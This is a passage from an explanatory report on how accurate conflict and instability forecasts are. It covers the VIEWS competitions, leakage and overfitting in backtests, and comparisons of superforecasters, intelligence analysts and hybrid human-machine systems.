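In February 2025, partway through the live year, PRIO reported that Conflictology led the rankings for both countries and squares. Two statistical models, one by David Randahl and Johan Vegelius and one by Patrick Brandt, were close behind for countries. Randahl and Vegelius's model, described in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), treats each country as moving between different states of conflict. Models from the Center for Crisis Early Warning at the Bundeswehr University Munich ranked next for squares.

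At that point, a rule simple enough to run in a spreadsheet was ahead of all 23 models. The rule could not warn of a new war, because it gives a country with no deaths in the past year a 100% chance of peace. But the largest wars of the period, in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, were already under way when the live year began. They probably had a large influence on the ranking, and recent history was a good guide to them.

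The live year ended in June 2025. The organisers had planned to publish a full evaluation that autumn, but PRIO's February 2026 report to its funder lists only the article on the competition's design and the teams' papers on their own models. PRIO keeps the scores on an online leaderboard.

One full-year result has appeared in a paper by Mittermaier and colleagues, who built the Munich models. They report that the models ranked first among all the contributions for squares. This does not settle whether the models beat Conflictology, which was the organisers' benchmark and not a contribution. In February 2025, the Munich models ranked first among the contributions but second overall. The paper does compare the models with Conflictology, but only in a backtest on 2018–2023.

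### How much the Munich model gained

The Munich model works in two steps. The first estimates the chance that a square will have any deaths in a given month. The second, trained only on squares and months with deaths, estimates how many deaths there will be if there are any. If the chance of any deaths is 3%, the final forecast is 1,000 possible counts, of which 970 are zero and 30 come from the second step. The team trained separate models for each of the twelve months ahead.

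The backtest compared this model with several simple forecasts. The table shows the average CRPS for squares.

| Year | Munich model | Conflictology with neighbours | No deaths anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.147 | 0.144 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 0.115 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.132 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.940 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.131 | 1.138 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.250 | 0.224 |

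The model beat the best simple forecast every year, but its lead ranged from about 10% in 2018 to 0.3% in 2022. In 2021 and 2022, a few extremely deadly months made up most of the average score, and neither the model nor the simple forecasts came close to predicting them.

To find out whether such small leads matter, the team simulated forecasts of varying quality. Missing another 10% of the cases in which a square had deaths in a given month raised the CRPS by 0.018 to 0.027. The model's average lead was 0.007, roughly equivalent to catching three or four more of every hundred such cases, and perhaps twice that if the forecast death counts were inaccurate. This is a real improvement, but an aid agency might not notice it.

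The lead came from countries with violence. Among countries that had deaths in the year being forecast, the Munich model had the best average rank. Among all countries, it ranked fifth out of six on the CRPS, because it always assigns at least a small probability to violence and about half the countries had none. Conflictology rules violence out in those countries, so it is not penalized there. For an early-warning system, a small penalty in peaceful countries is acceptable, because a forecast that rules out violence can never warn of it.

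The model was also better at forecasting where people would die than when. For one square of Cameroon near the Nigerian border, it forecast a more than 99% chance of no deaths, but a significant number of people died.

The scoring committee, which includes Philip Schrodt, planned to give the live year and the backtest roughly equal weight in the competition's final ranking, which would make the ranking a weaker test than the live year alone. Another live test is under way in Canada, where the defence department launched a competition in 2024 to forecast war deaths. Ten teams entered, and VIEWS supplied the data. PRIO expected the competition to finish in 2026.

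### A rival checks the VIEWS forecasts

While the competitions tested other people's models, Thomas Schincariol of Trinity College Dublin checked the forecasts VIEWS itself had published, in his paper *The geometry of conflict*. He had a stake in the result, because he was comparing them with his own model, ShapeFinder, and had been on a team in the 2024 competition. But the VIEWS forecasts were live, and he used the versions published at the time.

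ShapeFinder uses only data on past deaths. It treats the places and times of deaths in a conflict zone over the past 12 months as a three-dimensional shape, with two dimensions for place and one for time. It searches the record since 1989 for similar shapes. To compare two shapes, it calculates how much work it would take to move the deaths in one until they matched the other, a measure called the earth mover's distance. It groups the matches by what happened next and uses the average outcome of the largest group as its forecast.

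Schincariol compared ShapeFinder with VIEWS over four six-month periods, from January 2022 to December 2023. ShapeFinder had the lower error in over 62% of about 6,000 squares, though many of the differences were tiny. The gap was much wider for total deaths in whole conflict zones. Across 111 zones, VIEWS's typical error was about twice ShapeFinder's, assuming the paper's log ratios are natural logarithms.

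Most of the difference came from zones where violence was dying down and VIEWS forecast too many deaths. VIEWS also tended to forecast deaths across too wide an area. On the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, it forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares. ShapeFinder forecast that many in each of 8 squares, and 7 squares actually had that many. Both systems forecast too few deaths where violence surged, killing more than three times as many people in six months as in the whole previous year.

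This comparison favours ShapeFinder in two ways. Schincariol ran ShapeFinder after the events, although he chose its settings using data from the first half of 2021, before the test periods. The VIEWS team had also optimised its system for forecasts up to 36 months ahead, not six. Schincariol acknowledges that VIEWS might have performed quite differently if the team had designed it for the shorter period.

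The main comparison also had no simple baseline, so the result does not show that ShapeFinder would beat Conflictology. It does add to the evidence that past deaths carry most of the useful information, because ShapeFinder did better than VIEWS without using any of VIEWS's many economic, political and other variables.

ShapeFinder shares one of Conflictology's weaknesses, because it forecasts only for zones with deaths in the past year. About 10% of deaths in the test periods happened outside these zones. Schincariol notes that forecasting zero there is still the best way to keep error low, even though decision-makers particularly want warnings about such places.

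### CAST and conflictforecast.org

One of two other public systems that issue regular forecasts is the Conflict Alert System (CAST), run by ACLED, an organisation that records political violence around the world. CAST forecasts the number of violent events, not deaths, so its forecasts cannot be scored directly alongside those of VIEWS, which uses ACLED's data as one of its inputs. CAST also shows users the variables behind each forecast, which can help an analyst decide whether a warning makes sense, but a plausible explanation is not evidence that the forecast will be right.

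Mueller, Rauh and their colleagues run conflictforecast.org, which forecasts conflict from news topics and past violence. The site shows which topics raise or lower the risk in each country. The team scores its forecasts on total deaths over three and twelve months, which avoids penalising a forecast for getting the timing wrong by a few weeks.

Others have also scored its methods in live tests, because the team entered both VIEWS competitions. In 2020 its country forecasts came second on average MSE. In 2024 it entered a random forest that used past conflict and 15 news topics, but this was not among the leading models that PRIO named in February 2025. The team made these forecasts for the competitions, so they test its approach but not the forecasts published on its site.

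## Why can a model look better in a backtest than in use?

The benchmark random forest in the 2020 VIEWS competition did much worse on live months than on past ones, and the Task Force's model lost accuracy in the years after its builders chose its variables. Drops like these can come from errors that a careful researcher can avoid, such as letting the outcomes of the test events into the data. A change in why people fight, for example, can also make a model's forecasts less accurate, even if its backtest was flawless.

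### Outcomes that leak into the test

A test on past events is fair only if the model has no information about how those events turned out. If it has any, the test has a "leak". A live test almost entirely avoids this problem, because nobody knows the outcomes yet.

The best-documented leak in this field comes from a study of civil war onset. In *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset Data*, Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2016) compared a random forest with logistic regression, the traditional statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. The random forest had an AUC of 0.94, higher than that of any of three well-known logistic regression models. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, checked the code and traced the random forest's lead to how the team had filled gaps in its data.

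The team trained its models on one dataset and tested them on another. More than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, which the article did not mention, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values there. The team filled the gaps with software that it ran on the training and test data together. The variables the software used to estimate the missing values included the outcome, whether a civil war began.

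The software therefore filled each gap in the test set partly on the basis of whether war began. For example, agricultural exports as a share of GDP was an important variable in the random forest. In the original data, its values largely overlapped between countries where war began and countries that stayed peaceful, but the filled-in values for the two groups did not overlap at all. The filled-in values for peaceful cases clustered in nearly the same narrow range in the test data as in the training data, so the random forest could learn that a value in this range meant peace. Logistic regression could make less use of this pattern because it can only treat a variable as steadily raising or steadily lowering the risk.

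Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect with simulated data. They created 2,000 cases, half of them with a war, and one variable that averaged one standard deviation higher in the war cases. The best possible rule would classify about 69% of such cases correctly. They then deleted some of the values, filled the gaps as Muchlinski's team had, and measured the accuracy of a random forest. The more values they deleted, the more accurate it appeared. Deleting data cannot improve a forecast, so the extra accuracy had to come from information about the outcomes that entered the data when the gaps were filled.

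They then repeated the original study, but with a gap-filling procedure that used only the training data.

| Model | AUC reported in 2016 | AUC after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (Muchlinski and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression (Collier and Hoeffler) | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression (Hegre and Sambanis) | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression (Fearon and Laitin) | 0.69 | 0.54 |

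The corrected figures are a poor guide to how well these models predict, because the software still had to fill in 95% of the test values. A better comparison comes from a 2017 article by Colaresi and Mahmood, who reused the filled-in training data but tested their models on the years after 1988, for which only 19% of the values were missing. After correction, the AUC of their random forest fell from 0.91 to 0.75, while that of Fearon and Laitin's 2003 model rose from 0.77 to 0.79.

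Of the twelve civil war studies that Kapoor and Narayanan could check in full, four had leaks, and they were the same four that had reported a clear win for machine learning. The errors were hard to spot. Two other teams had already criticised the 2016 article, and its authors had revised their code in reply, but the faulty gap-filling stayed in. One of the critics, Wang, had even used the leaky data in his own analysis. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have found any of the four errors just by reading the articles. (Language models can have a similar problem if their training text describes the events in the test.)

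### Data that arrive late or change afterwards

In a backtest, a researcher usually takes the value of a variable for 2009 from today's version of the dataset, a value that a forecaster working in 2009 did not have. Mueller and Rauh point out that many standard variables, such as infant mortality and ratings of political institutions, come out up to several years late, and that their publishers sometimes recode old values.

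Recoding is the more serious of the two problems because the new value may reflect what happened later. An expert who knows that a country collapsed in 2011 may well judge its 2009 politics more harshly. A model like the Task Force's would be vulnerable to this, since most of its predictive power comes from regime type.

In an earlier version of their paper, Mueller and Rauh compared these standard variables with their own news-based model without allowing for delays or recoding, so the scores for the standard variables were an upper limit. Even so, among countries with ten peaceful years, the standard variables plus conflict history had an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.81 for news plus conflict history. News is also easier to backtest without hindsight because articles are dated. Mueller and Rauh still had to re-estimate their news topics for every month of the test, using only the articles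 published by then. Otherwise, topics shaped by the news of 2020 would have helped to forecast the wars of 2005.

A backtest can copy the delay, as the one in the 2024 VIEWS competition did by ending the data in the October before each test year. Mittermaier and colleagues note that the delay also leaves less training data. To forecast December 2018 from October 2017, a model has to learn how conditions in one month relate to deaths 14 months later. The latest starting month it could learn from was August 2016, because in October 2017 the deaths 14 months after any later month were not yet known.

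Cutting off the data at a past date does not reproduce every condition of live forecasting, such as delays in getting new data. In early 2015, the Duke forecasters had to carry old values forward for nearly every variable, so Yemen's rank stayed the same while its government was collapsing.

### Choices made after seeing the results

When researchers choose an algorithm, its settings, the variables or the score by comparing results on the test data, the result they report will be partly luck. This is the second-order overfitting described earlier. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong* (2019), found this problem in the same 2016 article. Muchlinski's team had used a single round of cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn and tests on it, both to tune the random forest and to estimate its error.

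Luck matters most when the test data contain few events. In *Forecasting Civil Wars*, Blair and Sambanis (2020) reported that their model, which used ICEWS data and was based on a theory of escalation, beat several alternatives with an AUC of 0.85. But their test data contained only 11 civil war onsets. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that AUC, and found that the model's lead over each of four alternatives was not statistically significant.

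With 11 onsets, the AUC is the average of 11 numbers, each the share of peaceful cases that the model ranked below a given onset. If one onset slips from the top of the ranking to the middle, the AUC falls by 0.5/11, or about 0.05. The width of the confidence interval also gives a rough idea of how much choosing the best of several models can inflate the score. If a team tried ten equally good models and luck affected each one separately, the best would score about 0.11 too high on average. The actual overestimate would be smaller, because all ten models would face the same 11 onsets and so share much of their luck.

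The choice of score caused a public dispute. Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, reported several mistakes in the escalation study and found that its main result depended entirely on smoothed ROC curves. An ordinary ROC curve based on 11 onsets rises in 11 steps. Smoothing replaces the steps with a continuous curve, which can have a different area under it. Blair and Sambanis (2021), in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?*, replied that the criticisms were "misguided or inconsequential" and that the disagreement came down to a minor technical question about smoothing.

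If smoothing is a minor question, a result that depends on it was never very secure. Kapoor and Narayanan's test supports this reading, because they used smoothed curves, as the original study had, and still found no significant lead. This doesn't show that Blair and Sambanis picked smoothing because it favoured their model, but outsiders cannot rule that out when researchers choose a score after the results exist. VIEWS avoided this problem in its 2020 competition by naming its main score in advance.

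There are ways to limit the problem within a backtest. Von der Maase (2025), in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, tuned a neural network on forecasts for 2013–2015 and reported its accuracy on 2016–2018. Mittermaier and colleagues tuned their models once, on data from before the first test year, and penalised settings that did much better on training data than on held-out data:

tuning score = held-out score − 0.5 × |training score − held-out score|

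With this rule, a setting that scores 0.90 in training and 0.80 on held-out data gets 0.75. A setting that scores 0.80 and 0.78 gets 0.77, so it is chosen despite its lower held-out score. These precautions limit overfitting by one team, but a whole field can still overfit by repeatedly testing models on the same years. Von der Maase used the VIEWS team's existing evaluation scheme, which makes the results comparable, but earlier models had already shown what worked on that period.

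### A world that changes after training

Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change from one period to the next. This can also happen within a single country. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (2019), Blattman, Dube and colleagues forecast local violence in Indonesia and Colombia one year ahead. Their training data for Indonesia began in 2002, during the separatist war in Aceh. Their test covered 2008 to 2014, when violence killed far fewer people and more of it concerned elections and natural resources.

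In one test, the researchers trained models on past years and forecast violence in the next year. In another, they trained models on all years in some places and forecast violence in other places. Information about changing conditions, such as commodity prices, rainfall and natural disasters, usually improved the forecasts for other places but seldom those for the next year. The researchers suspect the training years contained too few conditions like those of the test years.

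A backtest that holds out places, or random country-years, will tend to overstate how well a model forecasts, because the model can learn from other places in the same year. If the price of a crop collapses in 2009, for example, a model can learn the effect from one district and apply it to another. A live forecaster has no data from the year it is forecasting.

Kapoor and Narayanan found a gap of this kind when they corrected Wang's study. The three machine-learning models had AUCs of 0.78 to 0.82 on randomly chosen held-out cases, but 0.73 to 0.77 on a separate test set, where the best older logistic regression stayed at about 0.80. The more flexible models had probably learned details of particular countries and years that did not carry over. A backtest covers only past changes, so it cannot measure how well a model will perform after the next one.

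### The hard problem

A correct backtest can also mislead its users if most of the events in it are easy to forecast. Most onsets of violence are relapses, which are easier to forecast, so Mueller and Rauh treat onsets after ten peaceful years as a separate "hard problem".

One conflict forecasting system sorted the words of more than four million news articles into 30 topics, based on which words tend to appear together, and measured each topic's share of each country's monthly coverage. A random forest then combined these shares with the time since the country's last conflict death, its last month with 50 deaths, and its last month with 500.

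| Information used | AUC, all countries | AUC, countries with ten peaceful years |
|---|---|---|
| Past violence only | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News only | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Adding news did not improve the overall AUC, but among long-peaceful countries it turned a forecast that was hardly better than guessing into a useful one. So few onsets happen in those countries that the improvement did not show in the overall score. A developer who chose variables by overall AUC would have left out the news and ended up with a system that could barely warn of new wars there.

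The random forest mostly uses past violence for its first splits, then uses news once it has separated out the countries with recent fighting. News predicts better than past violence from about 30 months after the last violence. Before an onset in a long-peaceful country, newspapers write almost twice as much about terrorism as in other months, and less about subjects like trade and the economy.

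In a backtest reported in the earlier version of the study, Mueller and Rauh forecast whether violence would break out within a year. At cutoffs that caught between 10% and 50% of onsets, about 50–60% of the warnings were correct across all countries. For long-peaceful countries, only 10–20% were correct, which means four to nine false alarms for each correct warning.

### Where, but not when

Forecasts of where violence will happen hold up much better. Blattman and colleagues had unusually good data. In Indonesia, they used reports from 120 local newspapers and more than 400 other variables for each subdistrict. In Colombia, a network of Catholic priests supplemented the newspapers in remote areas. The table compares models that used all the data with models limited to traits that did not change in the data, such as rugged terrain and distance from major cities.

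| AUC for the following year | Indonesia, all variables | Indonesia, fixed traits | Colombia, all variables | Colombia, fixed traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violent incident | 0.814 | 0.805 | 0.851 | 0.830 |
| Five or more incidents | 0.935 | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.875 |
| Sharp rise in incidents | 0.841 | 0.840 | 0.798 | 0.768 |

The apparent success at forecasting escalation in the last row came mainly from picking out places where violence tends to jump. Fixed traits, such as mountains, did nearly as well as all the variables together, though they cannot indicate which year will be bad. The models did poorly at predicting whether a place would be more violent than its own average. The researchers concluded that even this "best case" fell short of a workable early-warning system.

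Knowing where violence is likely still helps a government decide where to station its police. Such forecasts also avoid several of the problems above, because they can use data such as the height of mountains, which is available on time and is not revised after a war.

These were backtests, but a study in Liberia came closer to a live test. In *Predicting Local Violence*, Blair, Blattman and Hartman (2017) trained models on surveys of Liberian towns and fixed their forecasts before they collected the next survey. Their best AUC, in a sample of 250 towns, was 0.74, well below most of the figures for Indonesia and Colombia. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the stricter test, because the Liberia models were also trained on far fewer places and years.

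### When the gap is only chance

A live score can also fall below a backtest score by chance. Suppose a coup model catches 75% of coups on average, and four coups happen in a year. It would have about a 26% chance of catching two or fewer, so roughly one such year in four would look like a failure. Telling a true recall of 75% from one of 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 20 events, or five to ten years of forecasts at two to four coup attempts a year. Similarly, a drop from 0.85 in the backtest to 0.70 on new wars would be within the margin of error for Blair and Sambanis's escalation model.

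Some systems have also held up in use. Most entries in the 2020 VIEWS competition did not do much worse live than in the backtest, and the same teams led at both stages. EMBERS met most of its targets while an outside body scored it. Both programmes forecast events that happen often, so they had many recent cases to learn from and their scores depended less on luck.

Luck can raise or lower a live score, whereas data leaks and model selection nearly always inflate the backtest score. One bad year is therefore weak evidence against a model, but a drop in performance across many models is harder to attribute to luck. Bowlsby and colleagues found a drop in all three published models they rechecked.

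## Did crowds of human forecasters do better than statistical systems?

Most of the systems described so far were compared with simple baselines or with each other. Governments also get forecasts from people, and an early large test of human forecasts had discouraging results. For a 2005 book, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) recall in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the experts struggled to beat even simple statistical models. But the experts did worst on long-range forecasts, often of five years or more, and Tetlock had promised them anonymity, so their reputations were not at stake.

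IARPA, the agency that funded EMBERS, then set out to learn how accurate people could be when they were trying to win.

### The ACE tournament

IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE) ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based research groups each recruited forecasters and tried to produce the most accurate probabilities. The intelligence agencies chose the questions, which ranged from the price of oil to clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea. One question from September 2011, quoted in *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, asked who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012.

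The tournament used an older form of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. For a yes/no question, this gives twice the score used elsewhere in this report, so it runs from 0 to 2, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.50. A forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not.

IARPA averaged the scores over every day a question was open. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens at the end. A forecaster who says 60% for the first 50 days and 90% for the rest scores 0.32 a day, then 0.02 a day, for an average of 0.17. Averaging this way rewards people who follow the news and change their forecasts quickly, whereas coup lists and VIEWS forecasts can't be changed once they are issued.

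Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Over the first two years, its best method beat the other teams by 40% and the plain average of a control group by 60%. The control group was volunteers the project had randomly assigned to work alone without training. The method was also on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts, but this is less informative because most questions about whether something will happen by a given date probably end in "no".

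These margins show that the Good Judgment Project forecast better than other groups of people. IARPA did not enter an instability model such as ICEWS in the tournament, so the results do not show how the crowd would have done against one.

### Training, teams and arithmetic

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments the project ran on its own forecasters. The 2,246 people who started the first year all had at least a bachelor's degree, and 83% were men. The researchers randomly assigned them to different kinds of training and different ways of working.

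The training took about 45 minutes, and the better version taught people to start with the base rate for comparable cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some forecasters worked alone and others in online teams of up to 25, where they shared articles and criticised each other's reasoning. After the first year, the researchers took the 60 most accurate people, the top 2%, called them "superforecasters" and put them in five teams of twelve.

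The table shows average individual scores in the second year, for questions that were open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

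In the first week of a question, untrained people working alone did little better than if they had answered 50% to everything. Everyone improved as the deadline approached, partly because the answer was becoming obvious. The first column is the most relevant to early warning, and the superforecasters had a large lead there. Their score of 0.25 is equivalent to always giving a probability of about 65% to the outcome that happened.

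Some of that lead came from effort. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The lead was not luck, because their scores did not slip back towards the average in the second year. But the researchers put all of the top 60 in elite teams, so they could not tell how much of the lead came from talent and how much from working with other good forecasters. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that accuracy was surprisingly consistent over time and that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness helped predict it.

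The largest single gain came from the way the project combined the forecasts. Its algorithm gave more weight to people with better records, gave less weight to old forecasts, and then "extremized" the average by pushing it towards 0 or 100%. A standard formula for the last step is:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

Here f is the average forecast, t is the adjusted one, and a is a number above 1 that researchers fit to past results. With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. Researchers make this adjustment because people hold different pieces of evidence. If several forecasters each reach 70% for separate reasons, their combined evidence supports a probability above 70%.

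Tetlock and colleagues estimate that better statistical methods improved accuracy by about 35% over plain averaging, and that recruitment, training and collaboration each added roughly 10%. The winning crowd's forecasts therefore came partly from a statistical system that used human judgments as its data.

### The claim about analysts with secret information

In November 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secrets. This became the best-known fact about the tournament, usually retold as superforecasters beating the CIA.

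Seth Goldstein, the IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on a classified network. Analysts in the market traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, so a price of 60 points out of 100 implied a 60% chance. On 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market, with an average Brier score of 0.15 against 0.23.

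This compared two crowds and two ways of combining their forecasts. The project's figure came from the forecasts of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters together, weighted and extremized. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company Good Judgment, acknowledge that it was not a score for superforecasters alone. They add that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, and that they do not know what he had seen.

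The research consultancy Arb argues in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) that much of the Good Judgment Project's lead over the analysts came from how the forecasts were combined. The project also ran a prediction market, which did about as well as the analysts' market on these questions. The plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. If Goldstein's team had weighted individual analysts' probabilities and extremized them (moved them closer to 0 or 1) in the same way, the lead might have shrunk considerably.

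Goldstein's team also picked the winning method from about twenty after seeing the results. This is a small problem, because several others came within 2% of it. A more serious problem is that the analysts may not have been forecasting on their own subjects. A commenter on Arb's review pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been betting on the price of the rouble.

It is fair to conclude that a well-organised crowd of amateurs without secret information was more accurate than a thinly traded market of analysts who had it. This is a striking result, but it doesn't show that secret information is useless, or that superforecasters know more about a country than its specialists do.

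The market may have been more accurate than the agencies' written reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and put the same questions to the market. Because the reports used words instead of numbers, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the actual outcomes.

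Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalysed the data and found that the result probably depended as much on the readers as on what the reports' writers believed. On the scale from 0 to 1, the estimates the readers drew from the reports scored 0.252, about the same as answering 50% every time, and the market scored 0.188. But the five readers, working alone, had also written down their own forecasts before opening the reports, and those scored 0.194, about as accurate as the market with its thousands of members. The readers who forecast well themselves also drew better forecasts from the reports.

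The agencies made little use of either crowd. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ended in 2020, and one official estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited it. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national security professionals for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*. Of those interviewed, 60% mentioned bureaucratic politics as an obstacle, 56% mentioned a lack of interest in probabilities, and only 8% cited difficulty of use or lack of transparency. Better accuracy would not have removed the two main obstacles, which could limit the use of a statistical system just as easily.

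### How accurate analysts' own forecasts are

The best direct evidence on analysts comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts rated the likelihood of each forecast from 0 to 10 in internal drafts, but the finished reports left these numbers out. For example, one analyst gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

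The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, with an AUC of 0.94 and a Brier score of 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forecasting the base rate every time would have scored 0.240. Their main fault was underconfidence, since events they called likely happened more often than they predicted. Mandel and Barnes applied the extremizing formula with a = 2.2, which cut the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They chose that value using the same forecasts, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

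Tetlock and Mellers were impressed but cautious in a reply, *Judging political judgment* (2014). Almost all the forecasts (96%) concerned the next year, and more than half had Brier scores of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. Tetlock and Mellers also noted that their own best teams had scored about as well over similar periods. Since nobody knew how hard the questions were, the scores were difficult to judge.

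The base rate is a weak baseline here because the analysts could phrase a forecast either way. For example, "President X will not win the election" counts as an event that happens if he loses. Such wording can push the base rate towards 50% even in a region where little changes from month to month. A model that always predicted no change would have been a more useful comparison and would probably have scored much better than 0.240, but Mandel and Barnes did not test one.

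The sample also left out about a fifth of the forecasts with numeric probabilities, because their outcomes were too ambiguous to score, and the 16% of forecasts without a numeric probability. When Mandel and Barnes gave the missing cases middling values to test whether the omissions mattered, the Brier score rose to between 0.09 and 0.10, which is still good. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), they examined 3,622 forecasts, were able to code 2,013 of them, and again found good calibration with some underconfidence.

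Officials are much less accurate when they answer quickly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) covers a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. Most of the questions concerned present facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and the officials had little reason to look anything up. Managers and colleagues had reviewed the Canadian forecasts before they reached a minister, which may explain why the same kind of people can be badly overconfident in a survey and slightly underconfident in a report.

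### People and machines together

After ACE, IARPA tested whether machines could improve on human forecasts. Its Hybrid Forecasting Competition began in 2017, and the two finalists were Raytheon's BBN Technologies and a team at the University of Southern California, according to USC Viterbi's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020). Volunteers chose which questions to answer, such as whether any G7 country would attack Syria before December 2018 or how much crude oil Venezuela would produce in October 2019.

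The Californian system, SAGE, let users consult a model's forecast before they made their own, so that they started from an objective benchmark. It then combined human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to sources with a good record, and corrected for overconfidence. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* reports an eight-month test of the system with 1,085 users and 398 questions.

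Machine forecasts improved the human average. The hybrid system was more accurate than a baseline of human forecasters who saw no machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters who could see the machine's forecast also did better than those who saw only historical data.

The gain probably depended on the type of question. Oil production has a long monthly record, which a simple program can extend more reliably than a volunteer can guess. A Western attack on Syria has hardly any record, so a program can add little to what people read in the news. Predicting next month's deaths in an existing war is like predicting oil production, while predicting the start of a new war is like predicting the attack on Syria. Early-warning systems most need to get new wars right, but an average over all 398 questions doesn't show whether machines helped with questions of that kind.

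IARPA also ran an open contest alongside the programme, called the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge. According to HeroX, which hosted it, outsiders built systems to answer largely the same questions as the Hybrid teams. For a second round, IARPA asked for new ways to turn crowd forecasts into accurate and timely ones, and Intelligence Community News reported the winners in *IARPA announces Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge 2 winners*. But winning only shows that an entrant beat the others. To judge whether software improved on people, one would need to compare each winner's score with that of a plain average of the human forecasts.

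The closest thing to a contest on instability itself was the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's Early Warning Project, which ran an expert opinion pool alongside its statistical ranking of countries. The experts gave probabilities for mass killings in particular countries and could update them as events unfolded, while the statistical model ranked every country once a year from slowly changing data. In principle, each method made up for the other's weaknesses.

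Comparing their accuracy is difficult because mass killings are rare. Suppose both methods forecast 20 countries for a year, and a mass killing begins in one of them. The model gives every country a 5% chance. The experts give 20% to the country where the killing begins and 5% to each of the others. On the scale from 0 to 1, the model scores 0.048 and the experts 0.034. The experts' lower score comes entirely from one country. If they had put their 20% on a different country, they would have scored 0.049, slightly worse than the model.

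### How far the questions match

The tournaments covered far fewer questions than an instability system does. ACE closed 85 questions in its first year and 114 in its second, on subjects from elections to commodity prices. A system that forecasts conflict every month in 160 countries produces 1,920 forecasts a year, even if it looks only one month ahead. People could not make that many forecasts with the attention that superforecasters gave to each question. Statistical systems can, which is a practical advantage even if they are less accurate on any one country.

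The choice of questions also helped the forecasters. People in the intelligence agencies wrote questions only about events they thought possible and important enough to ask about. A question about a coup in a particular country already identifies that country as a possible risk, which is a large part of what a risk list does. Systems that forecast for every country also have to find the countries at risk that nobody is asking about, such as Libya and Syria at the start of 2011, which the Duke team's model rated as almost free of risk. A good score on chosen questions is therefore weak evidence that a crowd would have spotted those two countries.

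ACE questions stayed open for only 102 days on average, while VIEWS forecasts up to 36 months ahead and the Task Force's model forecast two years ahead. The ACE forecasters could also revise their answers every day until a question closed. Arb is 95% confident that good forecasters beat simple statistical models, which is plausible over a few months with fresh news and daily revision. Tetlock's 2005 experts did worst at longer ranges, where news is less helpful and base rates matter more.

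Few of the questions were about the start of violence. The most relevant one, from September 2011, asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill at least one civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and gradually lowered their estimates. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman whose boat was fishing illegally in South Korean waters fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer, and the question resolved as "yes".

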